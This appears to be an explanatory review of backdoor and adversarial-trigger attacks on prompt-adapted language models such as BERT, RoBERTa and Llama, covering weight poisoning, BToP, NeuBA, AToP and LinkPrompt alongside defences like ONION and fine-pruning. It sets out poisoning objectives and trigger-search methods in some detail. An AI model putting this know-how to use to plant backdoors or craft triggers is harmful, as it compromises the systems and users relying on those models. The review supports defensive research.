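# Security threats to pre-trained language models adapted through prompts

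## How prompts changed what an attacker can reach

A pre-trained language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of general text before it is given a particular task. Few organisations can afford this training, so most adapt a model that another party has trained. One way is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task and changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The other is to leave the weights unchanged and put a prompt in front of the input. A prompt can be ordinary text that a person wrote, text that an algorithm found, or a short sequence of learned numbers that don't correspond to any words.

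Fine-tuning and prompting both build on material from strangers, such as web text, downloaded weights and shared datasets. An attacker who can tamper with any of it may be able to influence how the finished system behaves. The move from fine-tuning to prompts changed the risks from several of these sources. Weights that nobody retrains keep whatever a stranger put into them, and the prompt gives attackers another target.

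### From raw text to a classifier

Pre-training needs no human labels because the correct answers are already in the text. Models like BERT, which Google released in 2018, learn to fill in words hidden from a sentence, while models like OpenAI's GPT series learn to predict the next word from the words before it.

Suppose a shop wants to sort its customer reviews into positive and negative, and one of them reads "I would highly recommend this". In full fine-tuning, the classic method, BERT turns the review into internal vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or piece of a word) and one for a marker at the start of the text. The developer adds a classification layer, a small matrix of initially random numbers that converts the start marker's vector into a score for each label. Training on labelled reviews then adjusts the matrix and every weight in BERT at the same time.

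The new layer is hard to train when labelled examples are scarce. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, counted 2,048 new parameters for a two-label task on RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, which is a lot to learn from, say, 32 labelled reviews.

### The same review with a blank in it

Prompting avoids the new layer by turning the task into something the model already does. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PPT*, illustrate it with the same review. A template adds a few words and a blank:

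"I would highly recommend this. It was ____."

The model computes an internal vector for the blank; call it h. Every word w in the model's vocabulary also has a vector of its own, its embedding E(w). The model scores each word by the dot product of the two (multiply them number by number and add up the results), and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(E(w) · h) / Σ exp(E(v) · h), where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary.

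The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. If "great" scores 4 points higher than "terrible", it is about 55 times as probable, since e⁴ ≈ 54.6. In the last step, a table called the verbalizer maps "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative, so the review is labeled positive.

An attacker is mainly interested in h, because the embeddings and the verbalizer are the same for every review. Anything that pushes h towards the embedding of "terrible" makes the model classify a good review as bad, whatever else the review says.

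*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, 2021) uses the term "prompt-based learning" for this general scheme, in which a language model fills an empty slot in a template. Versions of the scheme differ in what gets trained.

Prompting a model with plain text requires no training. The user describes the task in words, sometimes adding a few solved examples, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) made this method popular. It was convenient but at first rather weak. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, while a fine-tuned version of Google's T5 with a sixteenth of the parameters scored 89.3 (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*).

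Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the template and the verbalizer but trains all the model's weights to make the right word more probable in the blank, without adding new parameters. Gao and colleagues tried it with 16 examples per label. On SST-2, which contains film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, accuracy was 92.7%, against 81.4% for standard fine-tuning on the same amount of data. On SNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 77.2%, against 48.4% for standard fine-tuning.

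On SST-2, accuracy was still 91.5% with deliberately bad verbalizers, "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative. With "terrible" for positive and "great" for negative, it fell to 83.2% and varied a good deal between runs. Even so, 32 labelled sentences were usually enough to train the model to write "terrible" after praise. In this setting, a few training examples strongly affect the model's output, which helps developers with little data and also anyone who can add examples to the training set.

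Prompt tuning keeps the model frozen and trains only a soft prompt. The model first looks up each token in the embedding table, which turns a review of n tokens into a matrix with n rows. A soft prompt adds p rows to this matrix. Unlike the rows a text prompt adds, which must be copies of token embeddings, these can hold any numbers. The model then processes all p + n rows as usual. Training compares the output with the correct label and adjusts the p new rows to make that label more likely.

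Du and colleagues put 20 such rows first, then the review, then the blank, and use the softmax and verbalizer as before. Lester and colleagues instead had T5 write out the label as text. With five rows, their largest model needed 20,480 trained numbers per task, while full fine-tuning would have required a separate copy of all 11 billion weights. At that size, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, but it fell short with smaller models. A heavier variant, P-tuning v2, also adds trained vectors at every attention layer. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) say it trains 0.1% to 3% as many parameters as fine-tuning, compared with about 0.01% for the input-only kind.

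People cannot read soft prompts, which matters a great deal for security. Lester and colleagues looked up the words nearest to their trained vectors and found the label words they had started from, but nothing else they could interpret. Someone who downloads a text prompt can at least look for a suspicious instruction, but a soft prompt is a block of numbers that can't be checked this way.

### Backdoors, triggers and how to count them

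A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. A sentiment model with a backdoor correctly labels "I would highly recommend this" as positive, but labels the same review as negative once the attacker adds the trigger, typically a rare word with no bearing on the meaning. A backdoored spam filter would be more useful to an attacker, because it would pass any message containing the trigger.

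Attackers plant backdoors by poisoning, which means corrupting something used to build the system: data, weights, a prompt, or the feedback that shapes a prompt. Other attacks leave the system unchanged and search for input words that make it err. Researchers often call those words triggers too, but the attacker has to find them by searching, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger and changes the model to respond to it.

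Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants it to match that of a model without the backdoor, because a drop might alert the victim. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's intended result.

To calculate the attack success rate, Du and colleagues insert the trigger only into inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target. If they counted every input, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 50% on a test set split evenly between two labels, because half the inputs already have the target label. Even the stricter count is hard to interpret without a clean model's rate for comparison, since a model's ordinary mistakes can land on the target label. With a clean soft prompt on BERT, Du and colleagues measured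 a "success" rate of 10.5% on SST-2 and 35.6% on RTE, an inference task where the same set-up was right only 54.5% of the time.

### Poisoned weights under full fine-tuning

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) is a natural comparison for attacks on prompts. The attacker publishes weights that contain a backdoor, perhaps on what looks like a mirror of a well-known model. The backdoor has to survive when the victim downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on clean data, with settings the attacker does not know.

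A neural network tends to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is usually a problem, but it makes weight poisoning harder, because the victim's further training can erase what the attacker planted.

Kurita and colleagues write the attacker's problem in two losses, where a loss measures how badly a model does at something. Let P(θ) be the poisoning loss of a model with weights θ: it is low when triggered inputs get the target label. Let T(θ) be the loss on the victim's task. The attacker wants P to be low after the victim has finished minimising T, and so faces one optimisation nested inside another. Their shortcut is to look at a single step of the victim's training. With learning rate η (the step size), that step changes P by roughly

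−η ∇P(θ) · ∇T(θ),

where ∇ marks the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, the change is positive, and the victim's step damages the backdoor by accident. So the attacker minimises

P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇P(θ) · ∇T(θ)),

which adds a penalty, with strength λ, whenever the two gradients conflict. An attacker without the victim's data can compute T on a similar public dataset.

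The second part of the attack is specific to text. The trigger is a rare word that hardly ever appears in the victim's training data, so fine-tuning barely changes its embedding. Before the poisoning starts, the attacker replaces that embedding with the average embedding of ten words strongly associated with the target label, such as "amazing" for a positive label, so the trigger starts out with the same association.

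The experiments used BERT on three tasks. On SST-2, the full method flipped 100% of negative sentences to positive, whether the attacker had the victim's exact dataset or only film, restaurant or product reviews from elsewhere. Clean accuracy was between 92.2% and 92.4%, against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. Simply training on poisoned data also reached 100% in three of the four settings, but in the fourth it flipped only 14.5% and lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points. Toxic comments passed as harmless 96.7% to 100% of the time. The attack was less effective on spam. With the victim's own dataset, it got 57.8% of spam through and barely lowered clean performance. With a substitute dataset, clean performance collapsed, which a victim would surely have noticed. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam are too strong for one odd word to outweigh.

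Triggers can be real names as well as gibberish. When the names of five technology companies were the triggers, the model classified every negative sentence mentioning those names as positive, and its accuracy on clean inputs was 92%.

The model starts to forget the attack when the victim trains it more aggressively. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the attack's success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 65%. Also using smaller batches lowered it to between 50% and 63%, depending on what data the attacker had. These settings reduce the accuracy of an unattacked model by about two points, and they protect only partially, since the toxicity filter still let through at least 82% of attacked comments.

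Kurita and colleagues also tried a detector. It adds each word in the vocabulary to sample texts, records how often the label flips, and compares this with how common the word is. Triggers stand out as rare words that flip the label unusually often. They were easy to spot in the sentiment and toxicity tasks but harder in spam, where the attack was weaker, and the researchers expected that triggers made of several words would require a better detection method. Checksums, the usual way to verify a download, only show that a file is the one its publisher released, so they don't help when the publisher is the attacker.

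Under full fine-tuning, an attacker can succeed but has to plan around the victim's training and know roughly what the task will be. Wei and colleagues point out that prompt tuning removes the need to plan around training, because the model is frozen and keeps whatever the attacker planted in it.

### What the attacker may control

Surveys have tended to sort attacks by stage. *Threats to Pre-trained Language Models* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2022) considers attacks by the publisher who pre-trains the model, the service provider who fine-tunes it and the user who sends it text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access to fine-tuning. An attacker may corrupt the training data, edit the weights directly, publish a poisoned adapter (a small add-on set of weights) for others to download, or upload data to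 a commercial fine-tuning service. The survey leaves out attacks that work through prompts or retrieved text alone, since those change no weights.

That exclusion makes sense for a survey of fine-tuning, but it leaves out much of what prompts expose to attackers. The table below compares the points of access.

| What the attacker controls | Full fine-tuning | Prompt-based fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Text prompt |
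|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training corpus | Victim retrains the resulting model | Victim retrains it, usually on few examples | Victim uses the resulting model as it is | Victim uses the resulting model as it is |
| Published weights | Victim's training can change every weight | Victim's training can change every weight, usually on few examples | Weights stay as published | Weights stay as published |
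| Task data | Labelled examples shape the weights and the classification layer | A few labelled examples shape the weights | Labelled examples shape the soft prompt | Examples sit in the prompt, or examples and scores guide an automatic rewrite; a hand-written prompt may use none |
| Prompt | None | Template and verbalizer | Learned vectors that people cannot read | Instructions in words |
| Run-time input | Text to classify | Text to classify | Text for the task | User messages, plus any documents or web pages the application adds |

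A sentiment classifier takes in a review and returns one of two labels. A model that follows text prompts receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of words, so an attacker can write text that the model treats as an instruction.

### From small classifiers to text prompts

Most early experiments attacked classifiers with a handful of labels, built on BERT, RoBERTa and models of similar size. In *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) count a model as small if a consumer graphics card can fine-tune it, and BERT and RoBERTa are well within that limit. The results of these experiments are precise and take little compute to reproduce. Applying them to the systems people use in 2026 requires more argument, because those systems mostly generate text and take their instructions from a system prompt (the standing text an application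 places before every user's message) and from any documents that come with the request. A generator has no verbalizer, so a successful attack has to be defined differently, for example as one that produces a particular sentence in the answer or an action the user never asked for.

Text prompts dominate in practice. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes prompts as the main means of programming the behaviour of language models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) provides firmer evidence from a small sample of 20 case studies of deployed agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without training the weights. Five used supervised fine-tuning, and four of those also used off-the-shelf models.

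Attacks on soft prompts threaten fewer deployed systems because soft prompts are much rarer in products than text prompts. Most commercial services accept only text, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a mistake in *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization*. In their test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, soft prompts kept improving as training data grew, while automatically optimised text prompts soon levelled off.

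The market has so far moved away from soft prompts. In June 2025, Wang, Xu and colleagues wrote in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* that soft prompts had "recently gained traction in APIs". Four months later, IBM withdrew prompt tuning from every region of its watsonx platform, according to its *What's new for watsonx as a Service*. As replacements, IBM's *Methods for tuning foundation models* lists LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights, and a variant of LoRA that needs less memory.

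Convenience probably explains a good part of this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists support for LoRA across the main open-source training and serving tools. A soft prompt works only with the model it was trained on, so changing models means training a new one. The software that runs the model must also accept raw vectors as input. That requirement made soft prompts the hardest of three methods to train and evaluate in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), because vLLM, a widely used serving engine, handled vector input differently from model to model.

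*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) gets around the serving problem by adding the learned vectors to the model's vocabulary as if they were new words, which an unmodified vLLM then serves like any others. The smallest LoRA adapter in that paper's comparison took up 1,442 times as much space as an average soft prompt. Researchers also still use soft prompts when the model has to stay unchanged. *SPADE* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, trains one soft prompt on human writing and another on AI writing, then checks which of the two makes a given passage more probable.

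## Triggers that carry over from pre-training to prompt-based models

Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the blank-filling task that a model learned in pre-training, so anything that disrupts blank-filling in the original model may also disrupt the finished classifier. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks based on this idea. BToP (Backdoor Triggers on Prompt-based Learning) plants a backdoor in the model before its release. AToP (Adversarial Triggers on Prompt-based Learning) does not change the model but searches for phrases that already cause it to make errors. In both attacks, the attacker has the public model and some ordinary text but knows nothing about the tasks that others will later train the model for.

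The experiments used RoBERTa-large on six classification tasks: detecting fake reviews, fake news and hate speech, judging sentiment in two sets of film reviews (IMDB and SST), and sorting news stories into four topics (AG News). The researchers trained the model on 16 examples per class, or 64 for the harder fake-review and fake-news tasks. Each task had four templates. Two were hand-written phrases such as "It was ____", placed before or after the text, and two were "null" templates that add only a blank.

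### A backdoor tied to the blank

Kurita and colleagues' attack targeted a specific task, so the attacker could train the model to label triggered reviews positive. An attacker who doesn't know the task can't do that, since the victim's classifier may not have a positive label. BToP avoids this problem with a task-agnostic backdoor, which ties each trigger to a target vector, a fixed internal output that the model produces whenever that trigger appears in the input. This output is h, the vector at the blank, which determines the word the model writes there.

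The attacker picks K triggers t₁ … t_K, each a single rare token, and K target vectors v₁ … v_K. Let D be a collection of plain sentences with one word hidden in each, and let h(x, tᵢ) be the vector at the blank when trigger tᵢ is in sentence x. The backdoor loss is

L_B = (1/K) Σᵢ (1/|D|) Σₓ ‖h(x, tᵢ) − vᵢ‖,

the average distance between the vector the model computes and the one the attacker wants. The attacker minimises L_B + L_P, where L_P is the usual pre-training loss and keeps the model good at filling blanks in normal text. Xu and colleagues used six triggers and trained RoBERTa-large on 30,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, going through them once. That is a trivial amount of work next to the original pre-training.

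The attacker doesn't know which labels the victim will choose, so the target vectors have to work for any of them. In RoBERTa-large, each target vector has 1,024 numbers and repeats a sequence of two 1s and two −1s 256 times. The sequence can be arranged in six ways, and any two of the resulting vectors are either opposite or orthogonal (at right angles).

Opposite vectors lead to opposite labels. Take a classifier with the label words "great" and "terrible". The gap between their scores is

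(E(great) − E(terrible)) · h.

If one trigger sets h to v and another sets it to −v, the gap between the two label words' scores keeps its size but changes sign. One trigger therefore produces "great" and the other "terrible", and the same would hold for "real" and "fake". A pair of triggers fails only when v is almost perpendicular to the difference between the two label words' vectors, which makes the gap close to zero. The six trigger vectors form three opposite pairs along three perpendicular directions, so all three pairs are unlikely to fail at once. This argument is only approximate, because RoBERTa applies one more small layer before the dot product and the victim's training changes the model slightly. The attacker can find out which trigger gives which label by sending the finished classifier one test sentence per trigger.

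The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which at least one of the six triggers changes the answer. It ranged from 98.1% on IMDB to 100% on AG News. Clean accuracy was 1.1 to 2.5 points lower than with an unpoisoned model on five tasks and 3.4 points higher on SST. Models trained on so few examples normally vary by that much, so the victim would have no reason to be suspicious. Training on up to 128 examples per class hardly affected the attack.

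The 100% result on AG News doesn't show that an attacker could make the model predict any topic they chose. The task has four labels, but an attacker needs only two triggers that lead to different labels to change every answer, because at least one of those labels must be wrong for any given story. The other five tasks have only two labels, so changing the answer is the same as choosing it.

### The same backdoor under ordinary fine-tuning

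BToP's main idea came from work on models without prompts. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced target vectors in an attack called NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack). NeuBA sets the output later passed to a classification layer, whereas BToP sets the vector at the blank. The attacks are otherwise nearly the same. Both use six rare tokens and target vectors far apart from each other, and both add a backdoor loss to the pre-training loss.

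NeuBA had to survive much more retraining than BToP. The victims fine-tuned the smaller, base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on 67,349 film-review sentences, 21,716 emails or 12,380 social media posts, while a two-label classifier in the BToP experiments usually had 32 examples. Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter measure of success. For each label the attacker might want, they measured the share of inputs from other labels that the trigger switched to it, and reported the best result. These rates ranged from 91.9% to 100% for BERT and from 96.7% to 100% for RoBERTa. On clean inputs, the poisoned models performed within half a point of an unpoisoned model. The method also worked on image classifiers, with small chessboard patches in the corner of the image as triggers.

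A classifier with an ordinary classification layer and tens of thousands of training examples also has this weakness, so prompts did not create it. The attacker doesn't need to know the task in that case either.

Fine-tuning makes the attack less predictable because the classification layer starts from random values, so the same trigger can lead to "positive" in one training run and "negative" in the next. On BERT, the success rate for negative sentiment averaged 93.1% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Prompts remove some of this randomness because the label words already have embeddings in the public model. An attacker who guesses that a sentiment classifier will use "good" and "bad" could in principle work out beforehand which label each trigger will produce, though Xu and colleagues did not try this.

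Zhang and colleagues also found that the trigger's rarity matters most in determining whether the victim's training erases the backdoor. With triggers that occurred in the victim's own training data, average success was much lower, and on the spam task it was under 20%. Success rose as the triggers became less similar to anything in that data. Higher learning rates also weakened the backdoor but lowered accuracy somewhat, much as Kurita and colleagues had found. An attacker can strengthen the attack by putting several triggers into one text. Using five triggers instead of one raised the success rate for negative sentiment from 93.1% to 97.5%.

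The best defence in these tests was fine-pruning. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, removes the units that stay mostly inactive, then fine-tunes what is left. This works if the units that respond to the trigger are mostly inactive on clean inputs. On BERT, it cut the attack success rates for sentiment from 100% to 8.7% and from 93.0% to 12.5%, and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. On spam, both rates dropped to about 2%, close to a clean model's error rate. It worked less well on offensive posts, 44.6% of which still passed as harmless with the trigger, although some of these are ordinary mistakes on a difficult task.

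Xu and colleagues did not test pruning against BToP. Choosing which units to remove would probably be harder with 32 labelled examples than with 12,000. Prompt tuning freezes the model's weights, so the backdoor would remain in them. Wei and colleagues warn that one poisoned model can compromise every task that shares it.

### Phrases that break an untouched model

Planting a backdoor only works if somebody downloads the poisoned model, but AToP works on models the attacker hasn't altered. The attacker searches for a short phrase that makes the original RoBERTa bad at filling in blanks, hoping that the phrase will also disrupt classifiers built on RoBERTa.

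The search uses plain sentences with one word hidden. Let y be the hidden word in sentence x, and let p(y | x, t) be the probability the model gives to y when phrase t is also in the sentence. The attacker wants to make

L(t) = (1/|D|) Σ log p(y | x, t)

as low as possible. Trying every phrase is out of the question, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²³ combinations of five. The gradient provides a shortcut. If e is the embedding of one token in the phrase and e′ that of a possible replacement, swapping them changes the loss by roughly

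(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to e. One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. Starting from a random phrase, the algorithm goes through it token by token, picks the replacements with the best estimates, measures their real effect, and keeps the five best phrases so far. Finding one trigger took 512 sentences of Wikipedia text.

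To make the search resemble the later attack, the researchers hid words near the start or end of the sentence, where templates usually put the blank, and inserted the phrase close by. One version of the search produced three all-purpose phrases. Another produced three for blanks at the start and three for blanks at the end, and the attacker used the set that suited the victim's template.

The best set, with five-token phrases matched to the position of the blank, had an average attack success rate of 49.9%. As before, this rate counts only inputs that the model had classified correctly, and an attack succeeds if any of the three phrases changes the answer. Three random phrases of the same length changed 17.7% of answers on average, so about a third of the effect comes from putting irrelevant words next to the blank.

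Counting the attack as successful when any of the three phrases works can overstate its success rate for an attacker who has only one try. Together, the three phrases changed an average of 49.9% of answers, so a single phrase changed on average between 16.6% (if no two phrases worked on the same input) and 49.9% (if all three worked on the same inputs). The comparison with random phrases is fair because it also allowed three tries for those.

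The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, that Xu and colleagues measured. The last two columns are for classifiers with an ordinary classification layer instead of a prompt.

| Task | BToP | AToP, five tokens | Random words | Fine-tuning: equivalent triggers | Fine-tuning: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 99.7 | 36.0 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
| Fake news | 99.8 | 61.8 | 12.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
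| Hate speech | 99.6 | 51.1 | 29.2 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| IMDB | 98.1 | 43.7 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| SST | 99.9 | 62.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| AG News | 100 | 43.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

AToP's success rate varies widely between templates. On AG News it averaged 43.9%, with a deviation of 38.3 points across the four templates, mostly because of their wording. Over both sets of five-token phrases, the attack changed 60.5% of answers on AG News when the template was a bare blank and only 7.6% when it was hand-written. For fake reviews, the figures were 70.1% and 15.2%. Writing a few sensible words around the blank is therefore an easy partial defence, although it made almost no difference for fake news (65.4% and 60.9%).

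The phrases are mostly button labels, video player text and scraps of HTML from web pages. Xu and colleagues think RoBERTa learned odd associations from poorly cleaned web pages in its pre-training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by running the same search on a model trained on cleaner data.

Phrases found on RoBERTa-large also worked on classifiers built on BERT-large, with an average success rate of about 41%. The success rate fell from 43.7% to 18.6% on IMDB, but fell little or not at all on hate speech and news topics. The BERT results have no random-word baseline, so some of that 41% may again be an effect that any irrelevant phrase would have.

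AToP became weaker as the victim models were trained on more examples, up to 128 per class, but BToP did not. The victim's data probably does not contain BToP's rare tokens, so more training is unlikely to change how the model responds to them. AToP relies on a general weakness in how the model fills blanks, which training on the actual task seems to partly correct.

### Whether fine-tuning would have been safer

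Xu and colleagues ran a similar search against models fine-tuned with a classification layer. These models classify text using the vector at the start marker, so they searched the public model for phrases that move this vector as far as possible, then tried those phrases on the fine-tuned models. Five-token phrases had success rates between 2.9% and 14.6%, on average about two percentage points higher than random words. Three-token phrases did worse than random words on four of the six tasks.

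Their explanation is that fine-tuning moves the start marker's vector so far that what the attacker learned from the public model no longer applies. Their plots of the vectors before and after training are consistent with this.

The comparison calls for caution because the paper doesn't state how many examples the fine-tuned classifiers had, and AToP itself fades with more data. On SST, the fine-tuned model's clean accuracy was 78.1%, near the 81.4% that Gao and colleagues got from 16 examples per label and far from the 95.4% that Zhang and colleagues got from the full dataset with a smaller RoBERTa, so it probably had little data. On fake news, however, the fine-tuned model's clean accuracy was more than nine points higher than the prompt-based model's, and it might well have had more examples.

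The two searches also differ in how closely their targets match what the victim's classifier will do. AToP attacks blank-filling, which the classifier will also use. The search against fine-tuning attacks the start marker, for which RoBERTa's pre-training has no task, so a large shift there need not affect the later classifier. The experiment shows that this particular search fails, but a better one might exist. Xu and colleagues say only that they had not yet managed to construct one.

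Even with these reservations, the gap between prompt-based and fine-tuned models is wide. AToP's phrases beat random words by 32 points on average against prompt-based models, while the counterpart phrases for fine-tuned models beat random words by two points. Random words also misled prompt-based models more often (17.7% against 7.0%), so some of their fragility doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

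### Evidence that prompts make models harder to fool

A year later, *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini et al., 2023) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. The study also used prompt-based fine-tuning, but on full datasets, and averaged the scores from four templates. Its attacks edit the input. TextFooler, for example, swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The researchers let it change at most 10% of the words in a text, or 30% for news stories.

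On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, RoBERTa-base was 28.2% accurate under the TextFooler attack when fine-tuned with a classification layer and 42.9% accurate when trained through prompts. The improvement was 6.7 points on SST-2 and 8.6 on AG News. It averaged 8 points across four attacks and three datasets, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The prompt-based models also did better than fine-tuned models that used adversarial training, a common defence in which models are trained on attacked examples. Combining prompts with adversarial training raised accuracy on BoolQ under TextFooler to 52.2%.

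Using four templates accounts for part of the gain, but a single template still reached 35.9% on BoolQ. The benefit also extends to smaller datasets. On AG News, a prompt-based model trained on 5% of the data was about as robust as a fine-tuned model trained on all of it. GPT-2, which predicts the next word, showed smaller gains of 3.8 points on AG News and 8.5 on BoolQ.

To find the cause, Raman and colleagues then removed the larger of the two new matrices from the classification layer, which raised accuracy on BoolQ under attack from 28.2% to 37.4%. Random new weights therefore seem to cause some of the loss in accuracy, perhaps by distorting what the model learned in pre-training. They also trained a RoBERTa that had never been pre-trained. Prompts gave this model no advantage, with 11.7% accuracy under attack against 14.8% for the classification layer, so the benefit depends on continuing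 the pre-training task. The choice of label words made little difference, as "jack" and "john" did practically as well as "false" and "true".

Graduate students also read the BoolQ texts, as a check on whether the attacks tested the models fairly. They got 85% of the unaltered texts right and 74% of the altered ones. Some of the edits had evidently changed the correct answer or made the passage confusing, and a wrong answer on those texts doesn't really show a weakness in the model.

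Both findings can be true because they concern different attackers. In Raman and colleagues' tests, the attacker can query the finished classifier repeatedly and tailor the edits to each text. AToP's attacker has never seen the classifier and adds the same few phrases to every text. A new classification layer makes the classifier more vulnerable to the first attack because the layer's random starting weights disturb a good pre-trained model. The same disturbance helps protect against AToP because the attacker can't predict it from the public model.

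On this reading, a prompt-based classifier inherits more from pre-training. It keeps both the model's knowledge of synonyms, which TextFooler has to overcome, and the strange reactions to stray web-page text that AToP looks for. The explanation fits both papers' experiments, but neither paper tested both kinds of attack on the same models. Raman and colleagues also used thousands of training examples for their main results, and AToP might have had little effect on models trained on that much data. An organisation with a large training set could perhaps use a template and be reasonably safe from both attacks, though it would still be exposed to a planted backdoor.

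### Filtering out the odd words

BToP and AToP both insert words that don't belong in the text, so an obvious defence is to remove those words before the classifier reads it. Qi and colleagues had already built a filter called ONION to do this. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), a meaningless word raises a sentence's perplexity considerably. ONION deletes each word in turn and uses GPT-2 to measure the change in perplexity. If perplexity drops a lot, the deleted word is suspicious.

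Xu and colleagues simplified the rule to remove any word whose deletion lowers perplexity at all, and tested it on hate speech and SST. It cut the success rates of the best AToP phrases from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech and from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST, below the rates for random words on an unfiltered model. Clean accuracy dropped by 5.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. The filter was much less effective against BToP, which still succeeded 87.9% of the time on hate speech and 79.7% on SST.

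The filter did surprisingly badly against single rare tokens, which should be easy to spot. The counting rule may be part of the reason. BToP succeeds if any of its six single-token triggers gets through, while AToP's phrases probably stop working once they lose a word or two. If three of the six triggers lead to the wrong label and the filter catches each independently with probability q, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − q³. A filter that caught 50% of triggers would leave a success rate of about 88%, and one that caught 59% would leave about 80%, matching the experiment. An attacker who could send only one message would do much worse against the filter.

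Other tests show where filtering reaches its limits. In *RAP* (2021), ONION gave satisfactory protection against two backdoors with rare-word triggers but failed when the trigger was a natural sentence, which hardly changes the perplexity. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, made AToP's phrases more natural with the same weakness in mind. They add a second term to the loss that rewards a phrase when the model can predict each of its tokens from the ones before it:

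L = L_adv + α · L_sem.

Here L_adv is AToP's objective, L_sem falls as the phrase becomes more predictable, and α sets the weight given to predictability. With α = 0 the method is AToP. On the same six kinds of task, the best α for each dataset gave success rates above 70% on every dataset and close to 100% on three, but an attacker with no access to the victim's task couldn't pick that α in advance. ChatGPT judged the new phrases more natural than AToP's in 52% to 93% of comparisons. People were less convinced, and the phrases still read like fragments of web headings.

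In Xu and Wang's test of a perplexity filter, five-token LinkPrompt phrases kept average success rates of 54.8% on SST-2 and 48.3% on hate speech. But AToP's phrases also kept 41.6% and 45.6%, far more than in the original paper, and the filter lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by about 10 and 16 points. Some of the weaker LinkPrompt phrases became more successful after filtering. Given the drop in accuracy, the filter was probably deleting words that the classifier needed, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned filter would work.

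ONION, which looks for out-of-place words, is useful against the triggers of 2021 and 2022, but attackers who plant backdoors have since moved to triggers that this kind of filter largely misses. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tests ONION on several backdoors in large language models. After filtering, the success rate of one attack, CBA, fell to between 25.8% and 49.6% on AG News and between 1.6% and 50.2% on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type. Three other attacks still succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on TREC.

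### Tests on generative models

The BToP and AToP experiments both used models that fill blanks. Xu and Wang also tried their phrases on two models that generate text from left to right. After they trained Llama 2 on the six classification tasks with LoRA, phrases found on RoBERTa changed its answers clearly more often than random words did. This much transfer is fairly surprising, since RoBERTa and Llama 2 have different designs and training data.

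Their results for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they used through OpenAI's interface without training it, are harder to interpret. The phrases changed between 23.8% and 64.2% of correct answers. The highest figure is for fake news, where the model was right only 54.9% of the time without the phrases, so its correct answers were mostly luck and easily lost. The lowest is for SST-2, where it was right 92.5% of the time. Xu and Wang give no random-word baseline for this model. They also counted an answer as correct only if the label appeared in its first five tokens, so a rambling reply to a confusing input would count as a successful attack. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the results may not hold for current models.

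The evidence for planted backdoors is stronger in generative models. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) describes backdoors in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. Unlike BToP, each backdoor targeted a known task, such as classifying sentiment or news topics. The attacker did not know how the victim would phrase the prompt or name the labels, so the paper measured success on prompt formats and label names that were not used in the poisoning. In every case, triggered inputs got the attacker's label more often than with a clean model, and in some cases they got it nearly 100% of the time. The poisoning also made the models worse at unrelated tasks, though most kept at least 75% of their original performance.

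Since then, researchers have turned to backdoors that do more than change a label. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant the sentiment of its answers or write code with exploitable flaws. The attacker trains the model to produce a particular kind of output, so does not need a target vector for a later classifier to map to a label.

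## Planted backdoors in models whose weights are frozen

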